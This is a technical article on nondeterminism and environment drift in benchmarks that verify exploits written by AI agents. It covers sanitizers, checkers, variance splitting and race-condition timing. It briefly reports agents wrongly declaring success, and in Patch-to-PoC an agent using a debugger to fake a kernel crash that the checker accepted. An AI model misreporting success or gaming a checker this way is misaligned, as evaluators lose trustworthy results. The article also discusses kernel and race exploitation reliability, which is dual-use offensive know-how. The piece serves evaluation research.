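# Nondeterminism and environment drift in automated exploit verification

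## How an exploit is verified by running it

Automated exploit verification tests an attack on software by running it against a copy of that software and using a program to check the result. Researchers use it to measure how well AI agents (language models that can run commands, read the output and try again) find and exploit software flaws. The agent submits a file or script, and the benchmark runs it and scores the outcome as a pass or a fail.

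Asking the agent whether it succeeded would take fewer resources, but agents sometimes get this wrong. In *CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, about 30% of one agent's attempts ended early, either because the agent gave up or because it wrongly declared success (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Running the exploit gives much better evidence, but it is still imperfect because the same unchanged exploit can pass once and fail the next time. The cause may be chance events inside an unchanged environment (execution nondeterminism) or a change to the software, hardware or services around the target (environment drift). An agent that repeats a task may also write a different exploit.

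### Vulnerabilities, exploits and checkers

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to break its security, such as a missing check on the length of an input. A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input or program that triggers the vulnerability, for instance by crashing the target. An exploit uses the vulnerability to achieve a security effect, such as reading a protected file. Exploits are much harder to produce than PoCs. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao et al., 2026) tested agents on 100 real vulnerabilities in compiled programs without source code, and the strongest agent produced a valid PoC for 88 and a working exploit for 20. The literature doesn't always separate the two terms. For example, CyberGym's instructions to its agents use the term "exploit PoC" where a crash is enough.

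The checker is the program that runs a submission and checks whether it worked. Its verdict is a pass or fail for one execution or for a stated set of executions. Reliability is the probability that a fixed exploit passes in a stated environment. A rerun executes the same exploit again without the agent, whereas a new agent run starts the task over and may produce a different exploit.

### Containers, images and virtual machines

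A program's behaviour depends on its compiler flags, library versions and operating system. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which bugs with detailed reproduction steps still failed to reproduce more than half the time unless all three matched exactly. Benchmark builders therefore ship each target with its environment.

The usual package is an image, a bundle of files that holds the program, its libraries and its settings. A container is a group of running processes that starts from an image. These processes have their own file system, process list and usually network address, but they share the host machine's hardware and kernel with every other container on that host. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which manages memory and decides which process runs when. Some of the old programs in CyberBinGym need an environment such as Ubuntu 16.04,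 a Linux release from 2016. An image can supply the libraries from that release, but the container still uses the host's current kernel.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and boots its own kernel. It starts more slowly than a container and uses more memory, but it keeps the kernel constant as well, though it still runs on the host's physical processor. Benchmarks need virtual machines when the kernel itself is the target, because an exploit run inside an ordinary container would attack the host's kernel. A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's disk, and often its memory, that lets the machine resume repeatedly from the same point.

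CyberGym's submission server uses about 10 terabytes of disk for its task environments. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) is a follow-up with 920 tasks in which agents find, trigger and patch a vulnerability. Each task needs a reproducible runtime in addition to the code, the reference PoC and the patch.

### One verification from start to finish

For example, a submission might be a malformed image file that should crash an image converter. To start the target, the checker creates a container from the task's container image and launches the converter. The result can vary even at this stage, because the operating system commonly places the program's memory at different addresses on each start, and the host may be idle or running fifty other containers.

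Next the checker delivers the submission. For a converter, it copies the file into the container and passes it to the program, a step that varies little between runs. For a network service, it has to open a connection and send bytes, and the service may not be ready, the bytes may arrive in different pieces, or the connection may drop. Wijayadi and colleagues had problems of this kind when they reran an agent on 20 tasks it had already solved, this time with standard protections compiled in. The agent solved two, and they list "service-delivery failures" among the reasons for the drop, so the protections do not account for all of it.

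The checker then waits, up to a time limit because the target may hang. This limit makes the verdict depend partly on speed. Suppose the crash normally comes after four seconds and the limit is ten. On a heavily loaded machine the same crash may take twelve, and the checker records a fail. Sharing a machine is not unusual. In the CyberGym experiments, Wang and colleagues ran the agents on the same computer that hosted the submission environment, though it was a large one with two 96-core processors. During the wait, threads and processes also take turns on the processor, in an order that can differ between executions.

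After the wait, the checker looks for a signal that the submission worked, in this case a crash report. It can miss a signal that arrives late. It can also mistake another failure for the signal, since a converter that runs out of memory also exits with an error code, and the vulnerability may not have caused it.

Recording the verdict is deterministic, but it loses information. An exploit with a reliability of 0.7 passes a single execution 70% of the time, and its recorded pass is identical to that of an exploit that never fails.

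Finally, the checker discards the target so that the next submission gets a fresh instance, which starts from a clean state and is used for only one trial. Reusing targets to save time lets files, open connections or damaged memory carry over from one trial to the next, so the second verdict depends partly on the first submission.

### What the checker looks for

For memory errors, the usual signal is a report from a sanitizer, a compiler feature that adds checks around a program's memory operations. When an operation is invalid, such as a write one byte past the end of a buffer, the check stops the program and prints the type of error and its location in the code. Without the sanitizer, the same write might land in unused space and have no visible effect. The checks therefore make a PoC much easier to confirm. They probably also make the verdict more consistent, because they detect the violation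 when it happens, even if no damage shows up later.

A crash does not prove that the agent triggered the right bug, so many benchmarks add a differential check. It runs the submission on both the vulnerable and patched builds and passes it only if the vulnerable build alone crashes. This check can give the wrong result when the crash is unstable. SEC-bench requires the sanitizer to report the correct type of vulnerability at the expected location. This rules out more accidental crashes, but it also fails a PoC whose memory damage surfaces somewhere else on a particular run.

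CyberGym is the standard example of crash reproduction. Its vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds random inputs to open-source programs to find crashes. The agent receives a short description of the bug and the unpatched code. It uses a script to send candidate PoCs to a containerised copy of the program, gets back the exit code and output, and can revise and resubmit. A PoC passes if it causes a sanitizer crash in the unpatched program but not in the patched one. Wang and colleagues found 759 PoCs that crashed the patched program. The check rejects these, although some had hit previously unreported flaws.

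Building CyberGym's tasks also required stable PoCs. The team first located each patch by a binary search through a day's worth of code changes for the earliest version where the reference PoC, the known working one from OSS-Fuzz, no longer triggered the bug. A PoC that triggers the bug only intermittently could mislead this search, because a vulnerable version looks fixed when the PoC fails to trigger the bug. The team then reran each reference PoC on both builds before accepting the task.

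Verifying an exploit requires evidence of a security effect, commonly a secret flag, which is a random string in a file that the attacked program has no right to read. The agent passes by submitting the string. The benchmark generates a new flag each time, so the agent can't guess it or recall it from training data.

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, contains 898 tasks of this kind, built from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine used in Chromium-based browsers, and the Linux kernel. The agent gets the code, a PoC and a description of the bug. It develops its exploit in a local container and then attacks a separate target that holds the flag. It can ask a controller to reset the target to a clean state. For kernel tasks, each connection gets its own virtual machine. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended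 vulnerability. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted after this check.

A captured flag and a reproduced crash are different evidence because CyberGym's checker runs the PoC itself, while in ExploitGym the agent runs the exploit as often as its two hours allow and only has to succeed once. The flag therefore shows that the exploit worked at least once, but not how reliably it works. If an exploit works one time in five and the agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The judge also adds some uncertainty. On 313 tasks that two different AI judges both scored, they agreed on 294, and people settled the rest.

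The two signals also require different builds of the same program. A sanitizer stops the program at the first memory violation, but an exploit works only if the program keeps running, so Wang and colleagues recompiled ExploitGym's ordinary programs without sanitizers. CyberBinGym uses both kinds of build, with a separate scorer for each. One scorer runs the PoC on hidden sanitizer builds of the vulnerable and patched versions, and the other compares the submitted flag with the secret in a victim container that runs the plain program. A result from one build may not hold on another. In an ExploitGym case study, the supplied PoC crashed a debug build of V8 but produced only a harmless error message on the release build.

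For web applications, the checker often looks for evidence in the state of the server. After the attack, it queries the server for a change that an outsider should not have been able to make, such as a new administrator account or an altered database record, or it tests whether the service still responds. The server must start each trial in a known state, because an account left over from an earlier trial looks the same as a new one. If the application writes its changes in the background, the checker must also wait for them.

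### Flaky tests, and how exploits differ from them

Unstable verdicts are familiar from ordinary software testing, where programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the code under test. A typical flaky test allows two seconds for a page to load when the page occasionally takes three. Engineers treat flakiness as a defect. The program is meant to give a definite answer, so inconsistent results indicate a mistake in the test, its setup or the program, which someone can usually find and fix with enough patience.

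Exploits mostly lack that foundation. Many of them rest on undefined behaviour, the term in C and C++ for operations whose result the language standard leaves entirely open, such as reading beyond the end of an array or using memory after the program has released it. The outcome depends on which bytes happen to be there, which in turn depends on the compiler, the allocator that hands out memory, and everything the program did beforehand, and nobody designed this to be repeatable. In 287 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, almost a fifth, the sanitizer reports that the program used a value it had never set. Wang and colleagues note in ExploitGym that in the Linux kernel, other processes disturb the memory an attacker is trying to predict, and many of the bugs depend on timing the attacker cannot fully control.

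One exception is an attack that inserts a command into a database query. It uses the database's documented behavior, and it will usually work again as long as the server is in the same state.

When an exploit involves undefined behaviour, though, a failed rerun is harder to interpret than a failed test. The failure may be noise from the testing machine, which a benchmark should remove, or it may reflect how unreliable the exploit itself is. An attack that works three times in ten is weaker than one that works every time, and if a benchmark made its targets so stable that both always passed, its results would no longer show the difference.

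## Three reasons a verdict changes between runs

An AI agent might solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday for any of three reasons. It may have written a worse exploit the second time. It may have written an equally good one that happened to fail when the checker ran it. Or someone may have rebuilt the container image overnight, so the exploit ran against a newer library. The benchmark records one pass and one fail in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

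### Agent, execution and environment

Agent variation means that a new agent run produces a different exploit. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs on the same task soon diverge. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) measured this for a vulnerability scanner in which an ordinary program selects suspicious places in the code and an agent then judges them. In ten scans of the same version of Pillow, a Python imaging library, the program selected the same places every time, so the differences in results came from the agent. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together they covered 243 locations, and only 56 of these appeared in all ten scans.

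*HAVE* (2026), a system for testing whether vulnerabilities are exploitable on a particular host, measures execution nondeterminism by running one exploit many times. Before each trial, it restores the virtual machine to a snapshot taken when the target was loaded and ready. It treats the trials as independent, with the same chance of success each time, and estimates the exploit's reliability as the fraction of trials that pass. No agent takes part, so agent variation can't affect the result. Exploits that have all worked at least once can still differ widely in reliability. When *Aftershock* (2026) reran 17 such exploits on clean virtual machines, 15 passed at least 80% of the time, one passed 30% of the time and one passed 10% of the time.

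Pinning, which fixes the exact version of each component, removes much environment drift but not all of it. *AgentXploit* (2026), a system that attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses, pins the vulnerable version, its dependencies, the containers, the time limit and the checker for every task. It still notes that packages and outside services may disappear, and that network or server delays change how long a run takes. It also notes that a provider can change a hosted model, which is drift on the agent's side and alters which exploits the agent writes.

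The distinction between drift and execution nondeterminism depends on what the benchmark specifies and records. If it fixes the container but not the host machine, a move to a slower host is drift, but it looks like random variation in the records.

Agent and environment can also be hard to separate, because some agents build the environment themselves. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a multi-agent system that takes a public vulnerability record, sets up the affected software, and writes an exploit and a checker. A manual review of 25 runs found that most of the variation came from the setup stage. Two runs of CVE-GENIE may therefore differ in both the exploit and the environment. To find out which difference changed the verdict, someone would have to save the exploit and environment from each run and try each exploit in each environment.

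### Checkers that are wrong every time

A checker can also give the same wrong verdict on every run. This is an error rather than flakiness, and reruns can't reveal it because the verdict never changes.

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that asks agents to attack 13 Android applications. It replays each submitted exploit against a fresh copy of the application, then runs hidden probes, which are small programs that test whether a security property still holds. One probe checks whether the phone location stored on a home-automation server has changed. When the team replayed 24 reference exploits, 5 triggered no application-specific probe, even though their effects were real. For four of them, the benchmark had no probe in the right place or no recorded starting state to compare against. The fifth needs a live victim to open the attacker's content, which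 can't happen in an unattended replay. These five exploits would probably fail every time if they were rerun a hundred times, and that would look like solid evidence that they don't work.

The opposite error is passing a submission that should have failed. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents reproduce Linux kernel bugs and used a script that counted any kernel crash as a success. In four cases the agent used a debugger to change the kernel's memory or call its functions directly, which caused a crash without triggering the bug. The team found these cases by reading the logs, marked them as failures and added a rule to catch them. Rerunning the same debugger commands would have produced the same fake crash.

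Finding such errors requires submissions whose correct verdict is known in advance. Zhang and colleagues replayed an exploit that does nothing in all 25 combinations of application and attack setting, and no probe triggered. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) present KEX-bench, a benchmark of 45 tasks that require a precise effect inside a Linux or Windows kernel, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen address. They tested the Linux checkers with 4 working exploits and 104 submissions that should fail, including faked output and crashes without the required effect. They ran each submission three times from a fresh virtual machine, and all 324 verdicts were correct. This is good evidence against consistent errors of the kinds they tried, but weaker evidence about flakiness, because an exploit that works 80% of the time still passes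 three runs in a row about half the time.

### Splitting the variance

The effects of the agent and of execution can be separated mathematically. For one agent and one task in a fixed environment, each agent run produces an exploit with some reliability R, which varies between runs because the exploits differ. If a run produces nothing usable, R = 0. The checker executes the exploit once and returns a verdict V, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

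For any one exploit, V is a biased coin toss with mean R and variance R(1 − R). The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, then gives the variance of a verdict across agent runs:

Var(V) = E[R(1 − R)] + Var(R)

E is the average over agent runs. The execution term, E[R(1 − R)], is zero if every exploit either always works or never works, and it grows as exploits get closer to working half the time. The agent term, Var(R), is zero if every run produces an equally reliable exploit.

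For example, suppose half of an agent's runs produce an exploit with a reliability of 0.8 and the other half produce nothing that works. The average pass rate is 0.4. The execution term is half of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.08. The agent term is the average of R² minus the square of the average pass rate, or 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16. The total variance is 0.24, with a third from execution and two thirds from the agent. The table compares this agent (B) with two others that have the same pass rate.

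| Agent | Exploits from its runs | Pass rate | Execution term | Agent term | Two executions of one exploit disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All have reliability 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 48% of the time |
| B | Half have reliability 0.8, half 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 16% of the time |
| C | 40% always work, 60% never do | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | Never |

Repeating the agent runs can't distinguish these three agents, because each run produces one verdict on one new exploit, and that verdict is a pass with probability 0.4 for all three. The variance is also the same for all three, since a verdict that is either 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. A thousand more runs would only measure the 0.4 more precisely.

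Rerunning the saved exploits separates the execution term from the agent term. Two independent executions of the same exploit disagree with probability 2R(1 − R), so half the disagreement rate, averaged over exploits, estimates the execution term. Subtracting that from the total variance leaves the agent term. Two executions per exploit are enough in principle, provided there are many exploits. Rerunning only the exploits that passed also works, because the probability that a run's exploit passes and then fails is E[R(1 − R)], which is the execution term.

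This method requires independent executions, so each needs a fresh instance. The exploit must also be suitable for replay. KEX-bench sets new target values for each run, so a saved exploit with an old value written into it will fail every time, however reliable it was. MobileCybench warns its agents about this and tells them to obtain new login tokens and identifiers when the exploit runs.

The environment must also stay fixed, since the formula has no separate term for drift. Suppose an agent writes the same exploit every time, and an update to the image lowers the exploit's reliability from 0.9 to 0. If half the runs come before the update and half after, the update alone makes Var(R) about 0.20. Running a reference exploit alongside each batch would expose the change.

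The agent term also includes some randomness from the target. If a good exploit fails by chance during testing, the agent may rewrite it and end the run with a different exploit, and the formula counts that difference as agent variation.

### Repeated agent runs on kernel bugs

Pu and colleagues took 100 bugs from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for exploiting the Linux kernel. For each bug, they gave an agent the security patch and a virtual machine running the kernel as it was just before the patch. The agent had up to ten hours to write a proof of concept (PoC). They ran the whole set twice with the same model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and identical settings.

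The agent succeeded on 56 bugs in the first run and 52 in the second. Although the totals were close, the result changed for 18 bugs, with 11 successes only in the first run and 7 only in the second. The agent succeeded both times on another 45 bugs and failed both times on 37. If every bug had had a 54% chance of success in each run, about 50 results would have changed. The agent therefore succeeded or failed fairly consistently on most of these bugs, while a smaller group could go either way.

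The team then retried the 37 remaining failures. A third round added one success and further rounds added none, for a total of 64. This total could only go up, because the team did not rerun the earlier successes. It counts the bugs that succeeded at least once and is weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

Drift in the target is an unlikely explanation, because a fixed script built each kernel and every virtual machine started from a snapshot with the same memory contents. But the experiment can't separate variation in the agent from variation in execution, because each run produced new PoCs. Half of the 18% disagreement, or 0.09, estimates the average variance of a bug's result between runs, including both sources. For any of the 11 bugs lost in the second run, the agent may have misunderstood the patch, or it may have written a sound PoC that failed to trigger the bug during testing.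 Pu and colleagues correctly conclude that individual bugs may be sensitive to randomness, but that conclusion doesn't distinguish between the two sources. Their system keeps the PoCs, so rerunning them on fresh virtual machines could show how much of the randomness comes from execution.

They also examined 13 bugs that failed in all of their experiments. For eight, the agent's explanation of the bug's cause was wrong or incomplete. For three, a difference in the environment, such as the kernel configuration, caused the failure. For the other two, the agent couldn't hit a short timing window. Since these bugs failed every time, they don't explain the 18 that changed.

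Jang and colleagues ran KEX-bench five more times with one agent, OpenAI's Codex using GPT-5.4, and gave it a reference PoC for each task. It solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks (40.8% on average) and 5, 6, 5, 3 and 5 of the 20 Windows tasks (24% on average). The standard deviation between runs was 7.2 percentage points for Linux and 5.5 for Windows, so results on the two sets look about equally stable.

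Some tasks were more stable across runs than others. The agent solved 21 of the 25 Linux tasks at least once but only 7 of the 20 Windows tasks. The Linux runs had 51 successes in total. If eight tasks had succeeded in all five runs, the total would be at least 53, with 40 successes from those eight and at least one from each of the other 13 solved tasks. So at most seven Linux tasks succeeded every time, and at least 14 had mixed results. At most seven Windows tasks had mixed results, because the other 13 never succeeded. These results don't show that Windows itself caused the difference, because the Windows tasks also demanded a different kind of effect, used different tools, and had a revised prompt with extra instructions on operating the environment.

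KEX-bench's scoring also hides some execution nondeterminism because, as in ExploitGym, an agent may try many times in one session and only has to succeed once. The four reference exploits passed all 12 of their executions, which suggests that the Linux machines and checkers are not very noisy. But those exploits were known to work, and those an agent writes under a tool-call limit may be much less reliable. The five runs therefore measure how consistently the agent's sessions succeed, not how reliable its exploits are.

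### Is MobileCybench's scoring deterministic?

Zhang and colleagues tested five agents on MobileCybench, with and without the application's source code and in two attack settings. In one setting the attacker controls a malicious app on the victim's phone, and in the other the attacker has only a low-privilege account on the application's server. They ran each of the 250 configurations twice. Both attempts triggered a probe in 47 configurations, only one did in 30, and neither did in 173. They attribute split results to the agent building a working exploit on only one attempt, reasoning that "scoring is deterministic" and that the same frozen probes graded both attempts.

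The probes were frozen, so both attempts were judged by the same rules. Given the same final state of the phone and server, a probe should return the same result. But the exploit has to produce that state in a live run on a new emulator with a new server, where timing and infrastructure can affect the outcome. The harness doesn't pin the host hardware or log the emulator's exact version. The team also raised the time limit for malicious apps from 60 to 180 seconds and regraded the four runs that had hit the old limit.

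The team's records include verdicts that depended on more than the exploit. Seven of the 500 runs scored zero because of an infrastructure error. In another case, the team restored a trigger after fixing an infrastructure fault, which changed the verdict even though the agent had done nothing new. The claim is therefore too strong if "scoring" includes running the exploit.

Their conclusion about the agents may still be mostly right. After the main experiment, they took the saved exploits from all 124 runs that had triggered a probe and replayed them on both vulnerable and patched builds. For 120 of these runs, the exploits worked again, with the replay showing the expected difference between the two builds for at least one known vulnerability. If the other four were chance failures, the execution term would be about 4/500, or 0.008. That would be roughly an eighth of the total variance between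 attempts, which is estimated as half of the 12% disagreement rate, or 0.06.

This estimate is rough. It could be too high, because at least one of the four exploits has another explanation. That exploit reaches the same result through two separate flaws, so patching either one alone doesn't stop it. The estimate could also be too low, because the team could test exploits against several known vulnerabilities, which may have given some of them more than one chance to work. Even if the true figure were three times higher, most of the variation would still come from something other than execution.

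Some of that remainder has causes other than ordinary randomness in the agents' choices. Zhang and colleagues trace some of the 30 split results to a model provider blocking the agent's work partway through, and others to a changed network setting. The Claude Opus 4.8 agent also changed during the experiment. It triggered probes in 9 of 30 runs with an older version of Claude Code and in 14 of 70 runs with a newer one.

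Split results were also much more common for the malicious app than for the remote attacker. When the first attempt triggered a probe, the second did too in only 27 of 41 configurations for the malicious app, compared with 20 of 22 for the remote attacker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the timing and setup of attacks on the phone vary more from one agent run to the next. Timing on the emulator could produce the same pattern even with a fixed exploit, so it would be best to rerun the saved malicious apps first, including those that failed.

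## Race conditions and timing

A race condition is a flaw in which a program's result depends on the order of two events, and the program doesn't control that order. Suppose a backup script checks that notes.txt exists and then copies it. If another program renames the file between these two steps, the copy fails. This interval is called the race window. The script might run a thousand times without failing, because the rename has to happen within that window, which may last only microseconds.

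The same pattern becomes a vulnerability when the program doing the check has more privileges than the program making the change. *Raising Security Awareness using Cybersecurity Challenges in Embedded Programming Courses* (Gasiba, Hodzic and colleagues, 2021) includes a student exercise with a function that checks whether a file exists and then changes its permissions. If an attacker swaps the file during the race window, the function changes the permissions of the wrong file. An exploit usually can't be timed exactly to this window, so it tries repeatedly and its success depends partly on chance, which makes races a source of execution nondeterminism.

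### Processors, load and added instrumentation

The scheduler is the part of the kernel that decides which process runs on which processor core, and for how long. A single core runs one process at a time, so an attacking program can act during the race window only if the scheduler pauses the target there. The exploit's chance of success therefore can't exceed the chance of such a pause. With two cores, both programs can run at once, and the outcome depends on their relative speed.

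Wei and Pu, in *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, model the two-core case with two durations, D and L. The attacking program checks in a loop whether the window has opened, and D is the time one round of this loop takes. L is the length of the period in which a round can start and still win the race. If a round is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance of success is L/D. The chance is 0 if L is negative, because the target always finishes first, and 1 if L is at least as large as D. With L at 10 microseconds and D at 40, the exploit succeeds a quarter of the time. If a faster processor reduces L by 10 microseconds without changing D, the exploit never succeeds.

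Their measurements, on machines from the mid-2000s, show swings of this size. They attacked the text editors vi and gedit, which both had a race window while saving a file. On a single-processor machine, the attack on vi succeeded 1.5% to 18% of the time for files of 100 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. On a two-processor machine, it succeeded every time for files of 20 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and 96% to 100% of the time for a one-byte file. In several of the one-byte failures, other processes had kept the attacking program from running at the right moment.

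The gedit attack never succeeded on one processor and succeeded about 83% of the time on two. On a newer and faster multicore machine, it almost never succeeded. That machine had cut the critical gap in gedit from 43 microseconds to 3, but the attacking program still needed 17 microseconds to begin its next step. When Wei and Pu reduced that delay to 2 microseconds, the attack began to succeed again. More cores therefore don't always make a race exploit more reliable, and p, the chance of success per try, depends on both the exploit and the machine. The L/D model explains the direction of these changes better than their size. It predicted a 35% success rate for gedit on the two-processor machine, less than half the observed rate, and Wei and Pu attribute the error to an imprecise estimate of L.

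Load also affects how often an exploit succeeds, because a busy scheduler pauses programs more often and moves them between cores. In the peer-reviewed study *Playing for K(H)eaps*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested 17 public exploits for memory bugs in the Linux kernel. They ran each exploit 5,000 times on idle virtual machines and on busy ones, where a web-server benchmark used about 81% of the processor time. Without any added stabilisation technique, 15 of the exploits succeeded less often under load and 2 succeeded more often. The median success rate fell from 33.5% to 6.1%. One exploit dropped from 96% to 0.3%, but another only dropped from 98% to 94%, so no single correction for load would work for all of them.

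One of the two increases in success rate, from 0.7% to 48%, may be an artefact, because the team excluded unfinished runs from the calculation and some of that exploit's idle runs hadn't finished after five minutes. The other increase, from 13.8% to 18.3%, is too large to be chance with so many runs, so load does sometimes help an exploit. We can't tell from the study how much of the overall drop comes from timing, because the web server also disturbs the layout of kernel memory, which these exploits need to predict, and Zeng and colleagues don't report race bugs separately.

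A virtual machine adds a second scheduler. The host decides when each virtual processor runs on a real one, so a machine with two virtual processors may briefly behave as if it had one. Guo, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Take a Step Further*, tested kernel exploits in virtual machines with two processors, under a simulated load that kept the processors almost fully busy. They accept that success rates on physical hardware may differ, but argue that the comparison between techniques should stay the same. That may be enough for ranking techniques, but a benchmark records whether one exploit passed on one machine, so the absolute success rate matters. The gedit results also give reason to doubt that comparisons always carry over.

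Debuggers and sanitizers also change the timing of a race because they slow some operations more than others. In *Aftershock*, Kareem Shehada and Zhiyun Qian had an AI agent write exploits for Android's version of the Linux kernel. For one bug, the agent's exploit worked while a kernel probe (a debugging tool) paused one of the competing operations. Without the probe, its attempts either missed the race window or crashed the kernel, and the agent ran out of budget.

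Gasiba and colleagues considered inserting a delay into students' code to make the race easier to detect. They decided against it because it would alter the submission, and they regard how to do it reliably as an open problem. Such a delay would be reasonable in a checker that only has to confirm that a race exists, but not in one that measures reliability, because the delay would change the result.

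### Tries, crashes and the time limit

A simple model shows how repeated tries add up. Each try succeeds with probability p, crashes the target fatally with probability c, or misses harmlessly. To succeed on the tenth try, an exploit needs nine harmless misses and then a success, which has probability (1 − p − c)⁹ × p. Adding up the corresponding terms for every try from the first to the k-th gives the chance of success within k tries:

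P(success) = p/(p + c) × (1 − (1 − p − c)^k)

A try is decisive if it ends in a success or a crash. The first factor is the share of decisive tries that succeed, and it is a ceiling on the product. The second factor is the chance that a decisive try happens before time runs out.

Suppose each try takes a tenth of a second, the checker allows 30 seconds, and p is 0.01. The exploit gets 300 tries and, if a miss never crashes the target, succeeds about 95% of the time. If the container gets only half the processor time, the exploit gets about 150 tries and succeeds about 78% of the time. The table adds two exploits with the same p that sometimes crash the target.

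| Crash chance per try (c) | 150 tries | 300 tries | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 74% | 88% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 50% | 50% |

When a try is as likely to crash the target as to succeed (c = p), continuing past 150 tries barely helps, because about 95% of runs have ended in success or a crash by then. An exploit that never crashes its target benefits most from extra time and loses most when the machine slows down.

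A reliability of 78% has no clear meaning unless the benchmark states the time limit and the CPU quota, which caps a container's share of processor time. If the benchmark runs one agent's exploits on a lightly loaded machine and another's on a busy one, the second agent can get a lower score for equally good work. Virtual machines within one experiment can also compete for processors. *Aftershock* used virtual machines with six virtual processors each on a server with 128 processors, so running more than 21 at once would force them to share.

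The example makes the simplifying assumption that a quota changes only the number of tries. Linux enforces a quota by letting a container run for part of each short period and then pausing it. If the exploit and its target are in the same container, they mostly pause together, and p may stay about the same. If they are in separate containers, one can pause while the other runs, and p may rise or fall. The model also treats the tries as independent, but a burst of load can make many tries in a row fail, and a failed try can leave the target in a different state.

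It is also useful for checkers to record why an exploit failed, because in the model a longer time limit can allow a run that timed out to succeed, but not one that crashed the target. Zeng and colleagues count a run as complete only when it succeeds or crashes the kernel. In the model, the success rate among completed runs is p/(p + c), whatever the time limit, so the drop they measured under load mostly reflects more crashes per success rather than more timeouts. A checker that counts timeouts as failures could report even lower rates for the same exploits.

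Restarting the target after a crash removes the limit that crashes place on an exploit's chance of success. Agents in ExploitGym can restart the target, so an exploit that often crashes it can still capture the flag. A checker that allows only one start would fail the same exploit whenever a crash came before a success.

Gasiba and colleagues measured how many tries it takes to detect a real file race. Their checker tests whether a student has fixed the permissions function by calling it repeatedly while a script keeps swapping two files. The checker reports the flaw if the function ever changes the wrong file, and reports nothing if that hasn't happened by the maximum number of calls. The team repeated the test 1,000 times on a laptop-class processor and found that detecting the flaw 99% of the time took more than 3,000 calls.

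If the calls are independent, each has at most about a 0.15% chance of exposing the flaw, so a checker that stopped after 300 calls would miss it more than 60% of the time. Bad luck here makes faulty code look safe, whereas in exploit verification it can make a working exploit look broken. Gasiba and colleagues recommend starting with 10,000 calls and measuring the detection rate again on each processor. At 0.15% per call, 10,000 calls would almost never miss the flaw. Measuring again is sensible because if another machine cut the chance per call to a tenth of that, 10,000 calls would miss the flaw about one time in five.

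### Seventeen Android exploits, ten trials each

*Aftershock* provides unusually direct evidence on the reliability of exploits written by an agent. Starting from public Linux patches, the agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 38 bugs on virtual Android phones. It turned 17 of them into apps that took full control of the phone. The checker launches each app on a new virtual phone that the agent can't access. To pass a reliability trial, an exploit had to gain full privileges and read a protected secret without crashing the kernel.

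Shehada and Qian ran each of the 17 exploits ten times, each time on a fresh instance. Seven passed all ten trials, five passed nine, three passed eight, one passed three and one passed one. The median pass rate was 90%, and 143 of the 170 trials (84%) passed. Ten trials give only a rough pass rate for any one exploit, but they are enough to separate the two least reliable exploits from the seven most reliable.

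These figures include some exploits that the agent had reworked. Twelve exploits reached at least 80% without further work. The other five fell short, so the pipeline had the agent try to make them more reliable, which cost $606 in model fees. Three of them then reached at least 80%, including one that went from four passes to ten for less than $8. The exploit that finished at 30% accounted for $305 of the total.

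The rework raised the number of exploits with at least 80% reliability from 12 to 15, but the median was already 90% before the rework. The median is the ninth-best result among the 17 exploits. Of the 12 that needed no rework, at least nine passed nine or ten trials, and at most six passed all ten.

Shehada and Qian attribute the differences mainly to whether the exploit has to win a race and whether it can safely try again after a miss, which correspond to p and c in the model. The seven exploits that passed every trial either didn't depend on chance or checked that conditions were right before taking a step they couldn't undo. Background network activity disturbed the timing of the exploit that passed three trials. The one that passed a single trial had race windows shorter than a microsecond and was also less reliable when the kernel rearranged its memory. If neither exploit ran out of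 time, the model implies a little over two crashes per success for the first and about nine for the second.

All 17 exploits had already passed the checker once before these trials, which favours reliable exploits. Suppose half of an agent's exploits work 90% of the time and half work 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. If each is tested once, nine out of ten exploits that pass will be from the more reliable half, and those that pass will have an average reliability of 82%. The selection in *Aftershock* was probably weaker, because the agent could revise a failed app and submit it again. But it did remove some exploits, including two that worked during development, where the agent ran out of budget while trying to make them work from a clean start. The 90% median therefore applies only to exploits that passed verification, and the median for everything the agent wrote would probably be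 lower.

Shehada and Qian also had the agent adapt nine of the exploits to Google Pixel phones. Of 14 combinations of exploit and phone software, 12 passed, including all six on the Pixel 10 and six of eight on the Pixel 9. Both failures involved the same exploit, even though it had passed all ten trials on the virtual phone and the agent could adjust it for the Pixel 9. The exploit also worked on the Pixel 10, and Shehada and Qian attribute the failures to differences in timing and scheduling.

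The 86% pass rate on physical phones isn't comparable with the 84% on virtual phones, because each physical phone result shows whether the agent eventually produced a working version, while the virtual trials repeated a fixed exploit. The exploit that passed only one of its ten virtual trials passed on both physical phones it was tried on. With a 10% chance of success and a single attempt on each phone, it would pass on both 1% of the time. More likely, the agent improved the exploit, tried it several times, or the timing on the physical phones was more favourable.

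### Race bugs as a class

Pu and colleagues tested a PoC-writing agent on 100 Linux kernel bugs and found that it reproduced race bugs less often than the others. In the first run with their stronger model, the agent reproduced 7 of 24 race bugs (29%) and 49 of 76 others (64%). With a weaker model, it reproduced 5 race bugs (21%) and 42 others (55%).

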